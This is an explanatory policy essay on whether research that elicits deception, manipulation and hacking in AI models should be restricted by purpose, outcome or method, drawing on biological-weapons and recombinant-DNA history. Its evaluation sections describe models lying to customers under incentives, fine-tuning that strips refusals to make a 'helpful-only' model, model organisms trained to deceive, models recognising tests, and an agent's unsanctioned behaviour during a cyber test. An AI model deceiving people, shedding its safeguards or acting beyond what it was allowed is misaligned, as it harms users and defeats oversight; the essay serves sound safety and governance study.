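# Should AI Safety Research on Deception, Manipulation and Hacking Be Restricted by Purpose?

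## What these evaluations do, and three ways to draw a line

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether, and how well, an AI model can do something harmful. AI companies run these tests before they release a model, as do government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and some independent groups. They want early warning of abilities such as lying convincingly or breaking into a company's network, so that somebody can build safeguards or hold the model back. The surest way to find out whether a model has a harmful ability is to get it to use that ability, or to do a harmless imitation. But most of the prompts, tools and training that bring out a harmful ability for a tester would also do so for a criminal.

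Biologists have faced a similar problem for about fifty years, because some experiments that help doctors prepare for an epidemic could also help someone start one. Governments have tried to permit the useful research and stop the rest based on its purpose, its results or its methods. It is an open question whether any of these approaches would work for research that pushes AI models to deceive, manipulate or hack.

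### One test of each kind

Deception means causing someone to hold a false belief as a means to an end. It is hard to test for because a model that states a falsehood may simply be wrong. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) addresses this by first checking whether the model knows the truth. The model plays a customer-service agent and can see the company's policy and the customer's record. The researchers ask it neutrally whether the customer is entitled to, for example, a refund to their card, and they score the case for deception only if it answers correctly. A simulated customer then asks for the money, while the model works under a private instruction that favours keeping it and never mentions lying. In another version, the instruction tells the model to deny the refund and make up a reason. Of the eighteen models, some rarely made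 false claims under the incentive alone, while others did so in several lines of business. The explicit instruction to deceive raised the rate for most of them.

Manipulation means changing what people believe or do by exploiting weaknesses in their reasoning or emotions, with or without false statements. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested one of Google's models on 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. Participants gave an opinion on a matter of policy, finance or health, discussed it with the model, which had a hidden goal, and then gave their opinion again. For some participants, the model was told to use manipulative tactics, and for others it was given only the goal. A comparison group read information cards instead of talking to the model. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict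 how much people's opinions changed, so counting those tactics is not enough to measure their effect.

Cyberoffence means finding and using flaws to enter, damage or take data from computer systems. Testers usually build a practice network and have the model try to break into it. One such network, "The Last Ones", would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026). No model the institute tested completed it when limited to fewer than 30 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. A practice network also serves as containment, a physical or technical barrier that keeps an experiment from affecting the outside world. Containment can fail, and in 2026 AISI published an incident report on an agent's unsanctioned behaviour during one of the institute's routine cyber tests.

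### Getting the most out of a model

A model that is only asked a question may do badly at something it could do well with help. Elicitation means bringing out the most a model can do by prompting it, giving it tools, training it further or removing its safeguards.

Testers start with prompting because it requires almost no resources. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025) lists prompts that encourage a model to think strategically or to split a task into parts. Testers can then give the model tools, such as a command line or internet access. They can also have the model produce many answers and keep the best one, or place it inside a scaffold, which is a program that guides the model through repeated rounds of acting and revising. None of these methods changes the model itself, but AISI cites research estimating that the gain is comparable to using five to twenty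 times as much computing power in training.

Further training does alter the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI further trained its own gpt-oss before release. Gpt-oss is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights, the numbers set by training, and train it further. OpenAI could not recall the model after release, so the team set out to do what a competent attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars would do. They trained the model on biology questions, which it could use a web browser to answer, and on 264 hacking puzzles from competitions.

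They also removed the safeguards by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none. Testers call such a version "helpful-only". On a set of long written questions about biological threats, the version for release scored zero because it refused to answer, while human experts scored about 20%. After the extra training, the model beat the experts. Anyone who saw only the first score would have thought the model harmless.

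Tests can understate risk when a model refuses, and also when the tester stops too early. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026) gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, which could put it over a company's threshold for dangerous ability. In AISI's own tests, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. The average run at the higher limit cost around $10, which is not much of an obstacle to an attacker. In later AISI work, the best models given 2.5 million tokens could complete, with 80% reliability, cyber tasks that take a human about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they could complete tasks that take about 14 hours at the same reliability.

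This is why testers care more about the best a model can do than about its average, a distinction drawn in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026). An attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once. *Frontier Lag* (2026) goes further, arguing that a claim about a model's abilities that leaves out how they were elicited is only a claim about a test set-up. By that standard, much of the industry had said very little about its models' abilities by late 2025. The EU's code of practice for AI developers asks for state-of-the-art elicitation, but when the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers, it found reports of such steps from only three: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

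The budget figures may not apply to deception and manipulation. AISI found that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, as in code and hacking, and that every model's performance levelled off early on a set of healthcare questions. Deceiving or manipulating a person may be more like the healthcare case, since a model in conversation gets little clear feedback on whether it is succeeding.

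### Measuring an ability or making one

Measuring an ability that a model already has differs from strengthening it, and the difference is clear in extreme cases. A tester who has a finished model attack a practice network is measuring its hacking ability. If a team instead trains a model on break-ins until it gets better at them, the team has created a new capability, and somebody could steal the model.

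Much elicitation falls between measuring a model's abilities and adding to them. AISI describes its elicitation experiments as designed to "unlock or enhance" dormant abilities, without distinguishing the two. In the OpenAI study, Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the end of refusals and to the browser, and part of it to a real increase in ability. In hacking, the original model had never refused, and the extra training changed its scores on the hardest puzzles by less than the margin of error. The same procedure thus mostly uncovered existing ability in biology and added almost nothing in hacking, and nobody could have been sure of that without running it.

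A test can also become a training tool. The team behind the refund test used its scores to train models further. Training for honesty made models lie less often when they had an incentive to. Training that rewarded deception did not make them lie more often, but in conversations with no incentive to lie, the lies they still told succeeded more often. Although it used the same cases as the evaluation, this training for deception is a modest form of enhancement. Some researchers enhance such behavior on purpose by building model organisms, a term borrowed from biology for AI models trained to have a fault, such as deceptiveness, so that researchers can study it.

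The *Singapore Consensus* (2025) is a statement of research priorities from a meeting of more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It says that researchers have to elicit dangerous capabilities, including hacking and psychological manipulation, to assess certain hazards, and that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful ability. It also suggests that companies and countries may find it in their interest to warn one another of what they discover. But it cautions that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities, as opposed to just testing for them, "could be sensitive to share". The passage doesn't explain how to tell the two apart, and the OpenAI study suggests that this is hard to do in advance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) restates the need for elicitation, adds deception to the list of capabilities, and warns that the worst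 behaviour found in a test is only a lower bound on the worst a model could do.

### Has AI its own gain-of-function research?

In biology, the enhancing kind of experiment is called gain-of-function research. It gives an organism a new or stronger property, and the policy dispute is about properties that make a pathogen more dangerous, such as the ability to spread more easily.

An early forum post, *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?*, asked whether AI researchers should think about some of their own work in the same way. The post, whose writer admitted to being "fairly confused", proposed calling an ability a capability if people want AI systems to have it, and a gain of function if "no sane person" would. Its example of a gain of function was a system's ability to tell whether it is operating in the real world. The post asked whether anyone should do such research at all and, if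 nobody does, how anyone will test a proposed safety method before it matters. In its thought experiment, a set of abilities would let a model disempower humanity, and a tool is meant to detect that a model is acquiring them. Building parts of that set looks like the work one would want to forbid, but it is hard to see how else to test the tool. The post also mentioned precautions, such as trying ideas only on very simple systems and keeping risky code off the internet, where it might end up in the training data of later models.

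One respondent pointed out that "gain-of-function" in biology concerns a few specific properties, and that nobody worries about a bacterium that gains the ability to make insulin. AI researchers would therefore have to decide which abilities are dangerous to develop, and the respondent suggested finding unknown software flaws as one. Another argued that all technology is gain-of-function research on matter, and that only the danger of the gained function counts.

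Later developments support the replies more than the author's definition. Many sane people now want models that find software flaws, because defenders can then fix them. Some leading models have also become able to recognise when they are being tested. The 2026 Singapore Consensus reports that, because of this, one group of testers concluded that its results were not reliable evidence of a model's real tendencies.

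### Purpose, outcome and method

Gain-of-function experiments are one kind of dual-use research, which is research that people do for a good end but whose results or products could also be used to do harm. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a case from chemistry in which researchers took an AI model for drug discovery, reversed its objective so that it sought toxicity instead of avoiding it, and within hours had a list of tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules. Until 2026, US policy had a narrower term, "dual-use research of concern", for life-science work that someone could directly misapply to cause serious harm.

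A purpose test permits or forbids research according to what the research is for. Companies apply a similar rule when they let staff take the company car on business trips but not on holiday, even if the car and the road are the same.

An outcome test permits or forbids research according to what the research produces, or what people can expect it to produce. A town has an outcome test for parties if it allows any kind of party as long as the noise at the neighbours' windows stays below a limit. The town can measure the noise on the night, or look at the size of the loudspeakers beforehand and refuse a permit.

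A method test is a rule that permits or forbids research according to how people carry it out. Similarly, a restaurant cook must keep raw chicken away from the salad, whatever the dish is and however well it turns out. In research, method tests usually cover containment and participants' consent.

Real rules often mix these approaches. A law may forbid a harmful product, which is an outcome test, but include a research exemption. If the exemption covers work "for the purpose of research", the law also uses a purpose test.

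Purpose here means the purpose of a project, not the researcher's private intentions. A scientist may run a deception test out of ambition or in the hope of getting a job at an AI company, but the project still measures deception. Someone with criminal plans can write a faultless research proposal. Reviewers cannot observe intentions, but they can ask whether the design fits the stated aim. The refund test has a knowledge check and a comparison group with no incentive to lie, and a team that only wanted to make a model lie better would have little use for either. A project can also have more than one purpose. The OpenAI study estimated a danger and helped the company decide to release a product.

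### What a restriction can act on

Whichever test a rule applies, it needs a means of enforcement. A funder can refuse to pay, though that does little to a company that pays for its own research. A law can ban an experiment or require review and containment first. It can also limit who may do the work, through licences or background checks. Access to models is another means of control, held largely by developers. They can let outside testers send questions to a model without giving them the weights, which would allow them to retrain it. Developers lose this control once they release the weights publicly.

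*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends combining several of these, including access that depends on verifying the user and their purpose, review by the researcher's institution, and limits on releasing exceptionally dangerous procedures. It adds that too much secrecy can obstruct independent safety research.

The last point of control is publication, where researchers already decide for themselves what to release. Wallace and colleagues described their training only in outline and did not release the retrained model. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of biological abilities, omits one prompt that its makers thought too risky to print. Akbulut and colleagues, whose experiments included instructions to manipulate people, published detailed testing protocols and the relevant materials so that others could run the same evaluation.

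## The Biological Weapons Convention: a ban defined by purpose

In biology, the purpose test with the widest reach is the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty that opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. According to *Biological Weapons Convention*, by the UN disarmament office UNODA, the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had prohibited using such weapons but not making or storing them. The convention bans that too, and UNODA now counts 189 member states.

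### What Article I bans

Article I has one rule for germs and toxins and another for weapons. Under the first, member states may not develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep germs or toxins unless both the type and the amount can be justified by "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. It allows any germ that has a peaceful use, but only in the amount that use requires. A laboratory may keep a little anthrax to test a vaccine, but a government that grows anthrax by the ton is breaking the treaty, because no vaccine trial needs that much. A strain with no peaceful use is illegal in any amount.

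A government cannot make a stockpile legal just by calling it defensive, because the kind and amount of material have to fit the defence the government describes.

Article I also bans weapons, delivery systems and other equipment that someone has designed for the hostile or wartime use of germs or toxins, and this ban has no exception for peaceful purposes.

A list of forbidden germs would have been easier to apply, because nobody would have to argue about what a germ is for. But the germs best suited to weapons are often ones that doctors need to study, and a list would have left out any that the drafters didn't know about. The convention covers agents "whatever their origin or method of production", so the ban included genetically engineered germs without an amendment, even though gene splicing was barely beginning in 1972.

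The drafters left two large gaps. One is that Article I does not mention research. Leitenberg, in *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research*, traces the omission to American and Soviet diplomats. Britain had proposed opening suspicious research to international investigation, and its later draft of July 1969 would have banned research aimed at producing the forbidden agents and weapons. The US gave up biological weapons that November, but the memorandum recording the decision still allowed research into their "offensive aspects" where defence required it.

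The other gap is that no international body has the job of checking whether a member's germs have the justification the treaty demands. Members agreed in 1986 to exchange declarations, and extended them in 1991. These cover matters such as high-containment laboratories, biodefence programmes and vaccine plants. According to Enemark's *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent*, few governments were submitting declarations by the mid-2000s, and those submitted were of poor quality.

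### Building the threat in order to study it

The hardest case for the criterion is a government that builds part of a biological weapon to learn how to defend against it. On 4 September 2001, *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits*, a newspaper report by Miller, Engelberg and Broad, revealed that the US had been doing this in secret. It described three projects, which resemble the model organisms of AI research.

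In 1997 the CIA began a project called Clear Vision. The agency had reports that at least one country was trying to buy a Soviet-designed bomblet, a miniature bomb that releases germs as a mist. Its spies failed to get one, so the agency had a replica built without a fuse and tested how well it spread a harmless substitute for the germs.

In Project Bacchus, the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency built a small germ factory in the Nevada desert from equipment that anyone could buy. The agency wanted to know whether a terrorist could do the same unnoticed. The factory produced two pounds of a harmless substitute for anthrax.

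Project Jefferson included a plan to recreate an altered strain of anthrax. Russian scientists had reported in 1997 that the strain could overcome Russia's vaccine in hamsters. The US had just decided to vaccinate its soldiers with a different vaccine and wanted to test that vaccine against the strain. It asked Russia for a sample but never received one. Enemark writes as if American scientists had made the strain by early 2001, but the Pentagon denied in September of that year that anyone had made it, and Leitenberg dates the final approval to mid-October.

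On the day the story appeared, Pentagon spokeswoman Victoria Clarke told reporters that the work was defensive and complied with the treaty, and that officials had put it through legal reviews and briefed Congress. The State Department published the transcript as *U.S Meeting Biological treaty Obligations, Defense Says* (2001). RFE/RL (2001) reported that the White House also called the research purely defensive.

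After the bomblet tests, a State Department official argued that the treaty barred even a partial model of a germ bomb, whatever the reason for building it. "A bomb is a bomb is a bomb," another official said. Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, a former general counsel of the US arms control agency, called the government's reading of the treaty a "gross misrepresentation", as Brugger reported in *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* (2001).

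### Did the projects break the treaty?

Enemark compares the projects with the text of Article I and finds Clear Vision the most likely violation. The CIA's lawyers had relied on its defensive intent, but the peaceful-purposes exception belongs to the paragraph on germs. The paragraph on weapons covers objects according to what their makers designed them to do, so on this reading the exception did not apply. In Enemark's example, a rifle used to stir paint is still a device for firing bullets. The missing fuse was probably a better defence. Intelligence officials insisted that the replica was only a "portion" of a bomb and could not have worked as a weapon, though the treaty does not settle whether part of a bomb counts as "equipment".

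The lawyers may be confident because the US statute implementing the ban extends the exception for peaceful purposes to delivery systems, although the treaty does not.

Bacchus is less clear. Its product was harmless, which suggests a peaceful purpose, but Enemark points out that the Pentagon had assembled everything needed to produce a biological weapon except the germ. The same factory could be described as equipment for hostile use or as a few ordinary commercial machines in a shed.

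Enemark thinks Jefferson came closest to being lawful. The plan was to make a gram or less, and Russian scientists had already described the strain in a journal, so the US was preparing for a threat that existed. Whether the threat exists is important. In 2003 a government-sponsored team in St Louis repeated an experiment that had made a mouse virus more dangerous, and tested drugs against the result. It then applied the same technique to cowpox, which can infect people. Enemark cites Susan Wright, a scholar who argued that without evidence of an existing threat there is no reasonable justification for creating the organism. He also cites Jonathan Tucker's warning that defenders tend to assume an enemy would approach a technical problem the way they would. If imagining a weapon were enough to justify making it, the research would never have to stop, and the US would keep responding to threats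 it had created itself.

A defender who waits for evidence may be too late, and the vaccine-resistant strain came as a surprise when the Russians published their work. But this is a stronger argument for developing vaccines and detectors that cover many germs at once than for creating a new germ that could leak or be stolen.

James Leonard, who led the American delegation that negotiated the convention, told the newspaper that the research, as its reporters described it to him, was "foolish, but not illegal". But Enemark also cites him for the view that the negotiators never meant to permit delivery devices for defence, because countries could then have built whole weapons piece by piece.

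### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union signed the same treaty but secretly went on making biological weapons on an enormous scale. In 1973 it founded Biopreparat, which looked like a state pharmaceutical company making vaccines. The military actually funded it to develop new weapons. Vaccines were good cover because making the most common kind requires growing the germ in bulk, with much the same equipment used to make biological weapons.

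The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet Moscow insisted that its work was defensive. Iraq said the same about its own programme. American intelligence agencies had suspicions, but according to Miller and colleagues the full picture emerged only in the 1990s, after officials from both countries had defected.

One of the defectors, Ken Alibek, a former deputy director in Biopreparat, later recalled that he and his colleagues had not believed President Nixon's 1969 promise to give up biological weapons. They thought the Americans had merely hidden their programme better. The promise was real, but without inspections the Soviet officials had little reason to trust it.

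Alibek also accused VECTOR, a Soviet virus institute, of using a vaccine project as cover. Its scientists had put genetic material from one virus into another, which he said was preparation for a smallpox weapon. The institute said it wanted a better vaccine. Leitenberg found closely related work at a US Army laboratory that was developing vaccines, and the same general technique in civilian cancer research. He concluded that nobody could settle the dispute from the two accounts alone.

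Outsiders can also wrongly suspect legitimate research. In 2001 a German campaign group, the Sunshine Project, accused the German army's medical laboratories of offensive work, partly because they had antibiotic-resistant bacteria. The bacteria had come from a Swedish laboratory with the resistance genes already in place. Biologists often add such genes as markers to tell which bacteria have taken up a genetic change.

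When Leitenberg first studied the problem in 1970, he concluded that one could perhaps tell offensive research from defensive, but largely by knowing or suspecting the purpose of the country's whole programme. He later conceded that this reasoning was circular, which greatly reduced its value. Judging an experiment requires knowing the programme's purpose, and the experiments are much of the evidence for that purpose.

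### When to believe a stated purpose

The American projects were far smaller than the Soviet programme, which is probably the best single reason to believe the American account. A gram of anthrax could plausibly be used to test a vaccine but would be of little use in a war. But the treaty sets no numerical limit. Clarke told reporters that the treaty allowed "small, limited quantities" of a known agent, words that do not appear in Article I, and could not yet say how much the Pentagon planned to make. The following year the Pentagon told the *Washington Post* that it set no numerical limits on the agents it held, though the amounts were generally small. Quantity is also a poor guide to purpose when peaceful work needs a lot of material, as vaccine production does.

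Secrecy did the most damage to the American case. Officials argued that openness would show enemies what the US could not defend against. That is a fair reason to withhold technical results, but a weaker one for hiding that a project exists. When reporters asked about the disclosures, Clarke said she did not think the level of detail revealed had harmed the programme. Leonard believed that experiments of this kind should be open to scientists and the public, as evidence of a "clean heart". As a compromise, Tucker suggested that governments describe their defensive programmes in general terms and leave out the technical details.

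Lawyers reviewed and cleared the projects, but they worked for the government, and in some cases for the agency running the project. Clarke described thorough consultation, but former officials told Miller and colleagues that the Pentagon never informed the White House about its germ factory and that nobody was responsible for checking all the projects against the treaty. According to Leitenberg, the Army's own infectious-disease institute had earlier declined to recreate the Russian anthrax strain because doing so might break the treaty. Another part of the government, with less experience of such germs, went ahead with the work.

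The US also left all three projects out of its declarations under the convention. Declaring them would have given other governments something to check, though it would not have proved that the projects were defensive, since declarations can be false. An undeclared laboratory also looks more suspicious when the press discovers it. A European official told Brugger that the US would have been the first to object if another country had done the same work, and that the disclosures would make it easier for other countries to pass off their own work as biodefence.

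### Talks on verification

Members had been trying to add inspections since a special conference in September 1994. Dando and Whitby (2025) recall this history as participants. The resulting draft protocol provided for declarations, visits to relevant sites (some unannounced), and investigations of suspicious outbreaks. In 2001 the US rejected both the draft and the negotiations themselves, as *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* (Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau, 2002) describes. The secret projects became public only weeks later. Administration officials told Miller and colleagues that the need to keep such projects secret was a significant reason for the rejection. Asked whether there was a connection, Clarke said "Absolutely not", and argued that the protocol would have made biodefence very hard and exposed commercial secrets.

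Inspectors would have been more useful for judging a program like Biopreparat than one like Project Jefferson. They can see whether a vaccine plant makes vaccines and whether it has machinery for filling bombs. But if they found a gram of altered anthrax in a freezer, they would still have to decide whether to believe the lab's explanation of what it was for.

In 2022 the members put verification back on the agenda and set up a working group on strengthening the convention. The group decides by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions, and in August 2026 the US questioned the phrase "legally-binding" in the passages on verification, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that by the end of that session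 the delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the draft report. They agreed on almost all the points on verification, but those points set out what future discussions might cover and give nobody the right to inspect a laboratory.

The group's last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027. Until the delegates accept the whole report, any of them can go back on the parts already agreed. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

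## The recombinant DNA rules: limits on technique and containment

In February 1975, a month before the Biological Weapons Convention took effect, biologists met in California to agree on limits for recombinant DNA, a new laboratory technique. The convention restricts germs according to their purpose, whereas the biologists based their limits on what the experimenter did and how the work was contained. A team trying to make a medicine therefore needed the same precautions as a team doing the same experiment out of curiosity.

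The recombinant DNA technique joins DNA from different species and puts it into a living cell. *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Talbot, 1983) describes a typical experiment. Scientists take a small loop of DNA, called a plasmid, out of a bacterium, cut it open with an enzyme and mix it with DNA from, say, a frog. Some of the loops close again with a piece of frog DNA inside. Once such a loop is back in a bacterium, the bacterium copies it every time it divides. The foreign DNA usually increases the bacterium's total DNA by less than a thousandth, but that can be enough to make a bacterium produce human insulin.

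### The pause of 1974

In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was working with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in newborn laboratory animals. Robert Pollack, a colleague at Cold Spring Harbor, worried that the tumour genes might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut and in most biology laboratories. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg held off because he could not be certain that he and his staff were safe. He also knew that many people entering the field were biochemists, who thought of viruses as chemical reagents and had never learned a microbiologist's safety habits.

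By the summer of 1973 other scientists, including Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, where it worked. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, Cohen and Boyer among them, published an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974). They asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria a new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The signers admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile research would suffer.

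The pause was voluntary and many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine reports that the whole field observed it. Time's *Doomsday* found no precedent for it since 1939, when a few physicists asked their colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that Germany might use.

### The meeting at Asilomar

The letter also called for an international meeting, which took place at the Asilomar conference centre from 24 to 27 February 1975. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, records 155 participants, 21 of them journalists. All came by invitation, and on the last day they voted on the conclusions by a show of hands. An overwhelming majority wanted most of the research to go ahead, with barriers suited to its danger.

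*Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) sorted experiments into minimal, low, moderate and high risk. Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature needed little more than the care a hospital laboratory takes. Putting DNA from mammals or birds into bacteria required at least a moderate-risk laboratory, because such DNA may contain hidden viruses. A few experiments had to wait, such as those using DNA from highly dangerous germs or genes for toxins. The organisers expected risk estimates to be "difficult and intuitive at first", and the participants agreed to start with the strictest standards and revise them later.

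The meeting's most useful idea was biological containment, which meant working with bacteria too fragile to live outside a laboratory. A bacterium that gets out will probably die. The participants wanted this second barrier because physical containment can reduce the chance of an escape but not eliminate it. The same is true of the practice networks that hold AI agents.

### How the 1976 guidelines worked

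The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research in the United States, turned the Asilomar principles into detailed rules. Its advisory committee first met the day after the conference ended, and NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976. They were stricter than the scientists had proposed, according to the Federal Register's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*.

Maxine Singer, one of the Asilomar organisers, explained the scheme to other scientists in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977). A scientist first checked whether the experiment fell into one of six temporarily prohibited classes. These included releasing a recombinant organism into the environment and making a plant disease more virulent or able to attack more species. For any other experiment, the scientist looked up the source of the DNA to find the two grades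 of containment required.

The physical grades ran from P1, an ordinary microbiology laboratory, to P4, a sealed one. The biological grades began at EK1, which meant using K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that does not usually settle in the human bowel. For EK2, scientists had to weaken the strain until only about one bacterium in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory. EK3 meant an EK2 strain that had also passed tests in animals. The table gives some of the grades for "shotgun" experiments, which use an unsorted mixture of an organism's DNA and so might pick up an unknown harmful gene.

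| Source of the DNA | Physical grade | Biological grade |
|---|---|---|
| Monkeys, apes and humans | P3, or P4 | EK3 with P3, EK2 with P4 |
| Other mammals, birds | P3 | EK2 |
| Frogs, fish and other cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 | EK2 |
| Most plants | P2 | EK1 |
| Harmless bacteria that swap genes with *E. coli* in nature | P1 | EK1 |

As the first row shows, a more secure laboratory could make up for a hardier bacterium. But in January 1977 NIH had not yet approved any EK3 strain, so a shotgun experiment with adult monkey DNA required one of the few P4 laboratories. Scientists could also reduce the containment required by removing uncertainty about the DNA. For example, bird DNA that was 99% pure and free of harmful genes needed one step less containment, either physical or biological.

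The scientist in charge estimated the hazard, trained the staff and reported accidents. NIH grant reviewers checked the estimate, and a committee at the scientist's own institution inspected and certified the laboratory.

NIH could enforce these rules by withholding money. Under the current version of the guidelines, an institution that takes NIH money for recombinant research must follow the rules in all its recombinant research, including projects funded by others. Privately funded companies were free to ignore them. Congress had 16 bills on recombinant DNA before it in 1977, but none reached the floor of either house. In 1980 NIH invited companies to comply voluntarily, and Talbot counted 51 that had registered their safety committees by 1983.

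The guidelines mainly tested method, but they also tested outcome, since several of the forbidden classes were defined by what an experiment would produce, such as a toxin or a drug-resistant germ. Purpose played a smaller part. Scientists were supposed to use the technique only where conventional methods could not give the same knowledge or benefit, and the advisory committee could lift a ten-litre limit on some experiments if they were of "direct societal benefit". Britain's rules of the same year relied more on method, since they prohibited no experiment outright.

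### What a biosafety level measures

The physical containment grades became today's biosafety levels. At level 1, scientists follow standard good practice on an open bench. Level 2 adds safety cabinets for work that might throw droplets into the air, and limits who may enter. In a level 3 laboratory, air flows inward so that germs do not drift out. Level 4 is an isolated laboratory where people work through gloves fixed to airtight cabinets, or in suits with their own air supply. These levels have inspired a proposal for "Deception Research Levels" in AI.

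Germs are classified into four risk groups. Group 1 germs do not cause disease in healthy adults. Group 2 germs cause disease that is rarely serious and often treatable, and group 3 germs cause serious or lethal disease that may be treatable. Group 4 germs are likely to cause serious or lethal disease for which there is usually no treatment or vaccine. Biosafety levels "correlate with but do not equate to" these groups, according to St. Olaf College's *Risk Groups*, so it is inaccurate to speak of "a level 3 virus", as people often do.

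The assessment starts with the risk group, but the scientist then also considers details of the experiment, such as how much of the germ it uses, how the germ spreads and whether the strain is weaker or stronger than usual. Dengue virus belongs to group 2, and scientists may grow it at level 2, but NIH recommends a higher level for infecting animals with it or studying how it spreads. For HIV, level 2 is enough for handling a patient's blood sample. Producing research quantities of the virus can be done in a level 2 laboratory with level 3 practices and equipment, and industrial volumes of concentrated virus require level 3 throughout.

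The local committee has to approve both the risk assessment and the containment level for most of the work it reviews. NIH concedes that risk assessment is "ultimately a subjective process", so two competent committees could put the same experiment at different levels. A rule based on method is easier to apply than one based on intentions, but somebody still has to judge the danger before deciding which method to require.

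### Loosening the rules

The 1976 guidelines required a review at least once a year. In June 1977, experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that E. coli K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. Most recombinant experiments used this strain, so the finding applied to many laboratories.

In December 1978 NIH lowered the containment grades for most experiments and exempted the least hazardous classes entirely. It also set up a procedure through which anyone could propose further changes. NIH published each proposal at least 30 days before the advisory committee discussed it in an open meeting and voted, and then an NIH official decided. Until 1982 the rules changed about every three months, nearly always towards less containment, less prior approval or more exemptions. NIH meanwhile paid for experiments to measure the risks. These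 gave the committee better evidence than the absence of accidents, which could have meant either that the technique was safe or that the precautions were working.

By 1983 scientists had made millions of recombinant clones, and Talbot knew of no actual harm. He was an NIH official describing NIH's own policy, but the exemptions have lasted. The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) lists many kinds of exempt work, including cloning DNA in *E. coli* K-12 or baker's yeast and buying genetically modified mice that need only the lowest level of containment. The cloning exemption does not cover DNA from germs in risk groups 3 and 4. Some experiments forbidden in 1976 are now possible with special permission. For example, giving a germ a drug resistance that could make a disease harder to control requires the NIH director's approval.

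For a few years, scientists took expensive precautions against a danger that turned out to be small. Berg later defended the early caution, and the National Library of Medicine's history credits it with calming the public in exchange for a brief delay. The delay would have been much longer without a procedure for correcting the first estimates of the danger.

### Three criticisms

Many people objected that scientists were regulating themselves. The organisers had chosen who came to Asilomar, NIH's advisory committee at first consisted entirely of scientists, and NIH was regulating research it also wanted to promote. The scientists could reply that they had raised the alarm themselves, against their own interest, and that the committee had asked for lay members. The committee got two lay members in 1976, and from 1978 at least six of its 25 voting members had to know about matters such as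 law, public attitudes or the environment. Each local committee also had to include two people from outside the institution.

In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped all P3 and P4 work at Harvard and MIT for six months and asked a board of residents to study the matter. The board included a nurse, a community worker and a former mayor who sold heating oil. None of its members knew anything about recombinant DNA. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended letting the research proceed under the NIH guidelines, with a few extra restrictions. So at least one group whose careers did not depend on the research reached nearly the same answer as the scientists.

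A more serious complaint was that the rules dealt with accidents and left out misuse. The 1974 letter and the Asilomar statement discuss germs that escape, and neither mentions anyone who might want to release one. Containment does little against such a person, because a weapons programme could meet every P4 requirement and anyone can read a published method. In the biologists' defence, governments had just banned biological weapons by treaty, and a laboratory safety committee would have been poorly placed to catch a state violating it. But the treaty did not provide for inspectors, so in practice nobody was checking for misuse. Under NIH's proposed replacement for the guidelines, local committees would consider security as well as safety "when appropriate".

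Critics also argued that a technique is a poor proxy for danger. The guidelines cover a harmless bacterium with an added gene, if no exemption applies, but not a deadly virus in its natural form. They also don't cover passaging, the practice of growing a germ in a series of animals or cultures until it changes, which can make it more dangerous without recombinant DNA. Regulating the technique was reasonable in 1976, because nobody knew which recombinant organisms would be dangerous, but it was easy to tell whether a laboratory was making them. This reason grew weaker as evidence led scientists to stop seeing the technique as especially risky, though the rules still singled it out.

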